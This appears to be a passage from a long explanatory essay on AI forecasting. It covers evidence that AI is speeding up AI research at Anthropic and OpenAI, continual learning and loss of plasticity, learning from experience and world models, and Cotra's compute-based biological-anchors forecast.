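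Models don't always do well on tasks with checkable results, either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for November. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Agents therefore can't yet do all the engineering that AI research requires, though it looks like more RL could close this gap, because programs can test much of the inference code for correctness and speed.

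### Patel's comparison with mathematics

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research needs less judgement than people assume. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but results in mathematics changed his mind. Models solved famous problems by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, although they rarely came up with new theories.

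That weakness matters a lot in mathematics, where the point of a proof is often to understand something better. But AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Patel writes that working through a long list of random conjectures would do little for mathematics, but that the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable.

His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Attention lets a network draw on distant parts of a text, and many researchers had already identified it as a way to handle long sequences and train in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, tireless searching might have found it sooner.

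A large company could search through combinations of known techniques. Suppose the right design combines five of 30 techniques. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and testing each for 100 GPU-hours would take about 14 million GPU-hours, or six days on 100,000 chips. But someone must first pick the right 30 techniques and a small test that predicts what works at scale, and both are much easier to identify in hindsight.

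### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, took a different view a month earlier. He agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, and he thinks AI could automate research on the architecture and training data of current kinds of model in two or three years. He expects experiments to become far easier to run, but he doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature".

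Lambert (2026) argues in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that designing and running experiments could soon be ten times faster, but forming hypotheses and building intuition won't be. Much of science is also communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, which he expects to stay slow too. He argues that current methods solve problems that people know how to state, and that progress in mathematics is an exception because its results are so easy to check.

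Recent history offers some support for each side. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 largely by scaling up RL on the same base model, so a very large gain didn't require a new kind of network. But researchers had to decide to train chains of thought with RL before they knew how well it would work, and an AI system limited to improving GPT-4o's existing training method might never have tried it.

There is little evidence that models can make such bets on research directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September account of its own work, reports that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The useless tests that models designed for METR also suggest that models lack this ability. Newsroom America notes that choosing a research direction is hard to train with RL because the feedback is slow and vague.

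Models are getting better at vaguer work, though. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Interpreting an unclear request takes some judgement, but choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next six months takes much more. The gains so far support the claim that engineering skill can extend to less well-defined tasks, but they don't show that it extends to research taste.

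### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the measure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, on which a model leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it ran fully autonomously.

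Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and models had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. The figure therefore depends on a model's judgement of how much models contributed.

Even if that judgement is accurate, leading 26% of the work would not by itself let Claude double the speed of research. If all tasks took equally long, and Claude did its share instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would take 74% of the old time, making it only 1.35 times faster. A doubling would have to come mostly from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

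The amount of code merged is even less informative. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The top tenth of agent users among its researchers increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, according to Patel. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By November, Udinmwen reports, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

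By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were also doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that this measures how long agents ran, not how much they discovered. An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends a day finding a better training method. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

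### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen of its employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

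According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

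The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

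A doubling of the index also wouldn't show that AI caused it. As nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic may have got its gains from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did, which could plausibly explain at least part of the change. METR had evidence on this point that outsiders don't have, including measures of pretraining and RL, training compute in each area and scores for unreleased models (METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

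To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the most important question.

There are some reasons to take that judgement seriously. METR took no payment except free use of Claude for the work, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low.

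METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". So if the doubling is real, it happened while people still made the most important contributions. This is fairly good evidence that faster research work can speed up progress, but it doesn't show that models have learned to direct research.

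### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result in two steps.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. If each had been adding one unit of progress a year, algorithms would have to add three units to raise the total from two to four while compute still added one, so algorithmic progress would have to triple. If algorithms had been responsible for nearly all earlier progress, algorithmic progress would only have to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this increase.

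Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute are equally important:

$$\text{research speed} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Labour and experiment compute are both measured relative to their old trends. If compute stays on its trend, labour has to rise fourfold to double research speed and ninefold to triple it. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out faster and estimates, with great uncertainty, that labour has to rise about tenfold, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day.

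Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This agreement offers limited reassurance because people can't easily tell how long their work would have taken without AI. Three researchers at smaller companies discussed the same subject in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to Lambert, one of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab, thought in September that a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity was about two years away. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten expected it to take five to ten years, because people still have to absorb information and choose the next experiment. Either Anthropic is far ahead of what these researchers had seen, or Cotra's estimate is too high, or the people making these estimates mean different things by a tenfold gain.

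For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in the models has to make the next one come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages:

- Better models provide more research labour.
- More labour produces more research, if there is enough compute for experiments.
- More research produces better models, if good ideas don't become too hard to find.

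Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the link from better models to research labour, but much weaker evidence for the other two links. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute counts against the view that compute strictly determines the pace of progress. However, compute could become a bottleneck as labour grows further, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs.

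Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* identifies two ways compute could slow the loop. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and each new generation of models can take months to train. If a training run takes three months, a company training one generation at a time can train at most four a year, however fast its researchers think. Better algorithms can ease both limits. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment lets a company run twice as many on the same chips.

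Lambert expects the obstacles to outweigh these gains, a view he calls "lossy self-improvement." He argues that AI can automate only a narrow part of research, that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and that under scaling laws each gain requires exponentially more resources. He thinks automated research mostly helps companies keep up the old pace as progress gets more expensive. He also doubts that companies can keep giving the same share of their growing compute to internal research when investors are watching their costs.

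### Ten years of progress at different speeds

The effect on a forecast depends on which of these pictures is right. Suppose transformative AI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace, which already included ordinary growth in compute. The table shows how long that progress would take if AI research were now going twice as fast, and how long it would take if half of the work couldn't speed up because it had to wait for compute.

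| Speed of the work that AI can accelerate | All the work accelerates | Half the work stays at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 10 years | 10 years |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Twice the old pace, doubling again after every five years' worth of progress | 3.8 years | 6.9 years |
| Twice the old pace, doubling again after every two years' worth of progress | 1.9 years | 6.0 years |

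In the last row, without a compute limit, the first two years' worth of progress takes one year. The next two years' worth takes six months, the two after that take three months, and so on. Most of the calendar time goes into the first few steps, so even a small delay in the next doubling would matter more than anything that happens near the end.

But with the compute limit, half of the ten years' worth of work takes five years however good the AI researchers become, and speeding up the other half further soon makes little difference. The competing views on how quickly the speed keeps doubling then lead to dates less than a year apart.

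METR's assessment is hard to reconcile with so strict a limit. If AI makes the other half of the work $s$ times faster, the overall speed is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/s}$$

which approaches 2 but never reaches it. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it raised the overall speed to about 1.8 times the old pace. That already requires $s = 9$, and an infinite $s$ would add only another 11%. Either Anthropic is close to a ceiling or compute holds up less than half of the work.

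Cotra's formula sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up algorithmic research. A hundred times more labour would make the research ten times faster, though each further gain would need a larger increase in labour than the last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how close any of them might be.

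### Whether the new methods would be enough

All of these calculations assume that we know how much progress is needed. METR measured progress mostly on well-specified tasks, and a company could improve twice as fast on those without getting any closer to continual learning or good judgement. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, another of the researchers in Patel's interview, describes a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an RL environment but continues to fall short on real work. He thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent.

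O'Neill raises a different doubt. Running millions of automated researchers in parallel may not matter if today's combination of transformers and RL is far from the best possible way for a computer to learn. The researchers would quickly exhaust what that combination can do, and would then need to find a replacement that their training hadn't prepared them to recognise.

Automated research could still achieve a lot with models of the current kind. Lambert reports that researchers find many of the RL environments they buy very poor, and he thinks the problems are clearly fixable. AI systems that could build many good environments would remove one of the main obstacles to training models on more occupations. That would require better engineering and reliable grading, but no new theory of learning. AI counts as transformative if its effect on the world is large enough, so training models to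 do most computer-based work this way might suffice.

If a new method is necessary, faster research raises the chance of finding it but doesn't determine when. Suppose human researchers have a 5% chance of discovering it each year, or 23% over five years. If AI lets them test promising ideas four times as fast, and discovery speeds up by the same factor, the five-year chance rises to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. But if the extra experiments only explore variations on current methods, as Lambert expects, the chance may stay close to 23% however many experiments the companies run.

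## Routes built on learning from experience

If today's methods stop yielding progress, one proposed replacement is an agent that learns mainly from the results of its own actions. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field, make the best-known case for it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system trained on human writing can become competent at many things but probably can't surpass people at many of the important ones, because that writing doesn't contain the theorems and technologies still to be discovered.

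The agents they have in mind would differ from a chatbot in four ways:

- They have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations, so they can adapt over months or years.
- They act and observe through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards come from consequences. Instead of an expert judging whether a cake recipe looks good, somebody eats the cake and reports back.
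- They plan by predicting what their actions will do, and they needn't reason the way people do.

Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced 100 million more using a proof checker.

The essay has held up only in part. It described progress from human data alone as visibly slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. It was right that practice against a checker could take AI past what people had proved. However, the models that solved famous problems in 2026 began as language models, so their success is evidence for adding experience to human text and little evidence about whether AI can do without that text.

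Silver raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence from agents that never imitate human data, according to the AI publication Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. They start from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learns in advance is only an approximation, so the agent must keep correcting it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The lab's algorithms learn without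 storing or replaying past data.

Neither founder gives a date for this, but Sutton now seems to expect more basic research than he once did. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. But at Oak Lab's launch he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed "fundamentally new ideas" (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). The theory of RL may need work too. Bowling and Elelimy object to the field's focus on optimal policies in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An optimal policy is a best way of behaving that an agent could find and then keep, so the concept suits an agent that can stop learning.

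### How networks lose the ability to learn

Training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A network that keeps training can also get worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed loss of plasticity with a long series of image tasks (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, but networks that got up to 88% right on early tasks did about as badly by the 2,000th as a linear network, which is a very simple kind. The researchers found that many of the artificial neurons in such networks become almost inactive.

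Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a little random renewal to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, the program keeps a running score of how much it contributes, $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$, where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the strengths of its outgoing connections.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming connections.
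3. It sets the unit's outgoing connections to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of updates, to give it time to become useful.

The renewal is very slow. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

| Test | Ordinary training | Continual backpropagation |
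|---|---|---|
| Thousands of two-object image tasks | Fell to about the level of a linear network | Stayed able to learn |
| 100 kinds of image, added five at a time | Ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch | No loss compared with retraining |
| Simulated ant learning to walk for 50 million steps | Improved for 3 million steps, then collapsed | Kept improving (with a small penalty on large connection strengths) |

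These are strong results for plasticity, but the experiments didn't test forgetting. In the first, nobody checked whether the network could still do the old tasks. In the second, the network kept training on all the old images, which an agent that stores no past data can't do. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That may be true, but these experiments don't show it.

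It also wasn't clear that large language models have the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, over and over. After each full cycle they gave a copy of the model 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Practice on the other languages helped the larger models at first, but eventually every model got slower at learning Vietnamese. The turning point roughly fits

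$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and $P$ the number of parameters outside the vocabulary table. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The three smallest models they tried on an unchanging mixture of the languages declined as well, so abrupt changes of subject can't be the whole cause.

According to the formula, a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, would reach the turning point at about 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Olmo 3 was pretrained on. This is a hundredfold extrapolation from the largest model tested, and the measured effect was small. Still, the estimate suggests that loss of plasticity isn't what keeps today's models from learning on the job. Loss of plasticity would matter more for a model that learned from all its users at once. A hundred thousand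 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would generate 32 trillion tokens in 73 days.

### What agents have learned without text

The clearest success of RL without human examples is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

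In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested whether such agents improve predictably with more compute. They used two games that generate new layouts each time: Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with many levels. Average scores were too irregular to extrapolate. Instead, the researchers ran every agent on the same set of games, counted which of each pair scored higher, and turned the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. For Craftax, they found

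$$\text{Elo} = 224 \log_{10} C - 1987$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase adds 224 points, enough for the agent with more training to outscore the other in about 78% of games.

They fitted the law to runs of up to $10^{17}$ FLOP and then trained an agent with 100 times more compute. The agent scored 54.0% on Craftax, compared with the previous published best of 20.6%. Its final ratings in both games were about 80 points below the prediction, which is fairly accurate for a hundredfold increase in compute.

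This agent needed 135 billion frames of play, or about 4,300 years of experience at one frame a second. The previous record needed 4 billion frames, though Zheng and colleagues were trying to use compute well, not to save data. Under their fitted law, the best use of ten times more compute is a network 2.7 times larger and 3.7 times more play, so a thousand times more compute would require about 7 trillion frames. Compute wouldn't be the obstacle, since GPT-4's training used about two million times as much as this run, but nobody can supply 7 trillion frames of experience running a business or a laboratory.

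Craftax also shows why an agent's progress in one world may not predict its progress in another. On most levels the agent must defeat eight enemies before it can go down to the next, but on the first it can walk straight into the dungeon below. Agents first learned to fight, then stopped when they discovered the more rewarding dungeon, and so lost a skill they would need later. During this switch a smaller network did better than a larger one, because the agent was replacing one skill with another instead of building on what it had learned. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

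### Why rewards are too rare outside games

An agent that starts without training on text has to reach its first success by chance. Typing at random on 30 keys, it would produce a particular 20-character command about once in $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ attempts. Games avoid this problem by awarding points along the way, as the simulated ant's task did for every bit of forward movement.

RL researchers have a partial solution, called temporal difference learning. The agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, and adjusts that estimate when the next situation looks better or worse than expected. If a chess position seems even and the next one seems winning, the agent raises its estimate for the first without waiting for the game to end. But the estimates have to start from rewards the agent has received, and distant rewards count for less. In the Craftax study, a reward counted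 for 0.1% less with each step of delay. At that rate, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 10,000 steps away keeps less than 0.005%. For a worker who takes an action every second, 10,000 steps is under three hours.

Silver and Sutton reply that many signals in the world could serve as rewards, such as profit, energy use, exam results and heart rate. They suggest that a second network could combine these to suit a user's request, and adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. Rewards would then be much more frequent but not equally informative, because a company's sales on a given day depend on many things besides the agent's last decision. They also acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulators, with one precise reward, to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

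### Planning inside a learned model

A world model, the part of an agent that predicts what its actions will do, could reduce how much real experience the agent needs. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that could recommend either a local gym or a podcast. It would use its world model to predict how each suggestion would change the user's sleep and heart rate, then make the suggestion with the higher estimated reward. It would then compare the prediction with what happened and correct the model.

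The agent can then try thousands of actions in its model for each one it takes in reality. This has worked in games. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of AlphaZero that learned its own model of each game, did better than a human tester on the typical Atari game after about two hours of play. It used roughly 500 times less data than an earlier DeepMind system needed for similar results. It remains unclear whether an agent can learn a good enough model of an environment larger than an Atari game.

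Errors compound in a long plan as they do in a long task, so a model that predicts 95% of steps correctly gets only 36% of 20-step plans entirely right. Sutton's proposed design, summarised in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, is meant to plan in larger steps. Suppose a robot learns that doors can be open or shut. It would set itself the task of opening one, learn a routine for doing it, learn to predict the routine's outcome, and then use "open the door" as a single step in its plans. A plan of three such steps, each predicted with the same 95% accuracy, would be entirely right 86% of the time.

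Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks that language models lack an adequate model of cause and effect. In his design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a network compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts how the summary will change, instead of predicting every pixel or word. The summary can leave out details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A second system would act, learn from the results and break large goals into smaller ones. A robot using one version moved unfamiliar objects on command, but such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

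Transformer doesn't report a date from LeCun. His company, AMI Labs, raised more than $1 billion without any plans for revenue, which suggests he expects a good deal of research first. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, another world-model company, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Language models took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Start-ups are paying people to film themselves doing everyday tasks such as laundry, and this first-person video is much harder to collect than text, so world models could take longer.

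Language models may also learn world models on their own. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. But another model gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York even though its internal map was full of impossible streets, which made its directions unreliable when roads were closed. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee an accurate world model.

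### Byrnes and the brain

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects language models never to reach superintelligence, no matter how much companies extend them with RL and scaffolding. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. With essentially the same brain design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes expects a future AI to use a brain-like form of RL, in which the system learns a model of the world and plans with it.

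He thinks this new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, or between 2030 and 2050. His other estimates are far more unusual. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. He expects that once the approach does anything impressive, superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of further work. If he is right, trends in compute and benchmark scores are almost useless for predicting the date, and there might be hardly any warning.

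The brain is proof that some algorithm can learn this way, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes himself says the dozens of theories of the cortex disagree and have produced only toy simulations. Some of the brain's speed may also come from evolution. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests in Transformer that people may simply be better at learning what matters in the human world.

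The gap is hard to measure, as driving shows. A reporter for Transformer learned to drive in just over 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles. If the reporter averaged 30 miles an hour, Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. But people spend years learning to see, move and guess what others will do before they start driving, so the true ratio must be smaller.

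Copying a particular brain needs the least new theory of learning, but engineers would need an extremely detailed scan and a simulation that behaves like the original. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes. A forecast for this route therefore depends on progress in scanning and neuroscience.

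### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Dwarkesh Patel made the more practical case against current language models in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to help with transcripts, video clips and essays. He rated them five out of ten and complained that they stayed there, whereas his human editors kept noticing small things and improving. He wrote that instructing a model through its prompt is like teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

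This lengthened his timelines. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and the same odds that by 2032 it could learn any office job as easily as a person does. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He also expected a sudden jump once someone solved the problem, because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

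One reply is that a model can keep its experience in its context, the text it is working from. At 10,000 tokens for each hour of thought, six months in a job comes to about 10 million tokens. A context of one million tokens would hold about two and a half weeks of work. Notes and summaries can cover more, but they leave out details. Patel found that a coding agent would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for it.

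Byrnes doubts that even an unlimited context would be enough. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that a model trained to imitate people can only combine the kinds of ideas it learned in training, and that a new understanding may lie far outside them. He accepts that repeatedly retraining the model might work, but then the retraining program would be doing the learning, rather than the model itself.

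Retraining needs little compute. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on those 10 million tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or two millionths of its pretraining compute. The hard part is getting the model to draw the right lesson from a few examples without damaging its other skills. Dohare and colleagues noted in 2024 that new data usually has either too much effect or too little, so developers mostly retrain from scratch on old and new data together.

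Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that RL could do this much as people do, by noticing when something went well and reinforcing it. He thinks current models are worse at this only in degree. In his view, they learn less from each experience and are too easily fooled about whether they succeeded. He expects that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would already work for Patel's own podcasting tasks if a company turned it into a product.

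Companies were optimistic too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and that Anthropic's Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That prediction looks too optimistic, since in June 2026 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still described continual learning as a fundamental frontier for language models. They cite a 2026 method for preserving both old knowledge and plasticity in models with more than a billion parameters, but its developers tested it on only eight tasks, which may be too few for loss of plasticity to appear.

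Nevertheless, agents that rely on notes and occasional retraining instead of continual learning can now finish some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. But a job in which the worker's value comes from months of accumulated knowledge demands much more, so it isn't yet clear whether these substitutes will be enough.

Even if transformative AI needs a new paradigm, the wait for one could be short. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, asks how new it would have to be. Deep learning dates from about 2010, the transformer from 2017 and reasoning with chains of thought from 2024. A missing piece as modest as chains of thought might take a couple of years to find and scale up, whereas a replacement for deep learning would probably take much longer.

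One of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected companies to begin with crude weekly and then daily fine-tuning, and automated AI research to find something better soon afterwards. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* still put true AGI a decade or two away, though the results in mathematics later changed his mind. In 2025 the two disagreed mostly about whether faster AI research would produce the missing method sooner, and much less about whether AI needed it.

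## Forecasts built on training compute

Forecasters cannot extrapolate the discovery of a new learning method, but computing power has grown steadily enough for them to try extrapolating that. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors". Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that, if run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

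Cotra's date is when training transformative AI becomes affordable, not necessarily when it arrives. *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her report, suggests treating the date as a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force method and someone might find a quicker one. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

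### Cotra's calculation

Cotra used the human brain as evidence of how much computation a transformative model might need, and made six estimates. One starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, and has a median of about $10^{28}$ FLOP. Another counts the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, about $10^{41}$ FLOP. She gave these two a combined weight of only 15%, and gave 10% to a third estimate based on the size of the human genome.

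Most of the weight, 65%, went to three estimates for an ordinary neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low. The three neural-network estimates use the product

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

- $F$ is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For text, that is three or four words.
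- $H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that the model needs for one useful piece of feedback.
- $N$ is the number of such pieces of feedback, or samples, that a model of that size needs.

Cotra's central value for $F$ was about $10^{16}$ FLOP. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her central total of $10^{32}$ FLOP corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{14}$ samples.

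The three estimates differ only in $H$. The last column of this table is a simplified calculation that starts from the $10^{23}$ FLOP used for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Horizon | Range of $H$ | Central requirement | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ FLOP | 2036 |
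| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 2041 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ FLOP | 2045 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these assumptions imply about 2.5-fold growth a year. She also capped spending on a run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her weighted forecast gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

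### The horizon as an assumption about RL

A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, so its effective horizon is about one second. A model that learns by RL to run 12-day research projects, and gets feedback only at the end of each, has a horizon of about a million seconds. If it needs as many samples as the first model, it needs a million times as much compute. That increase would take six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, 11 years at 3.6-fold growth and 15 at 2.5-fold growth.

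Cotra regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty in her model. She allowed for long horizons mainly because a transformative model might have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. The obvious way to train this ability would be to have the model learn many hard skills from scratch, such as a new kind of mathematics. Learning each skill would count as one sample and might take the model as long as it takes a person.

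Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether the number of samples really grows in proportion to the horizon. They trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each right answer. Then they made the problem artificially harder by having the algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers as well, over a horizon $h$ of up to 256 steps. The number of answers a network had to give before it reached 99% accuracy roughly followed

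$$n = a + bh$$

where $a$ reflects the difficulty of the task itself and $bh$ is the cost of working out which answer earned the reward.

Suppose $a$ is 100,000 and $b$ is 1,000. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 steps then about doubles the number of answers, from 101,000 to 200,000, but lengthening it from 100 to 10,000 steps raises it about fiftyfold. Cotra's proportional rule is therefore too pessimistic for short horizons and about right for very long ones. Hilton and colleagues couldn't tell whether any realistic task is long enough for the second term to dominate.

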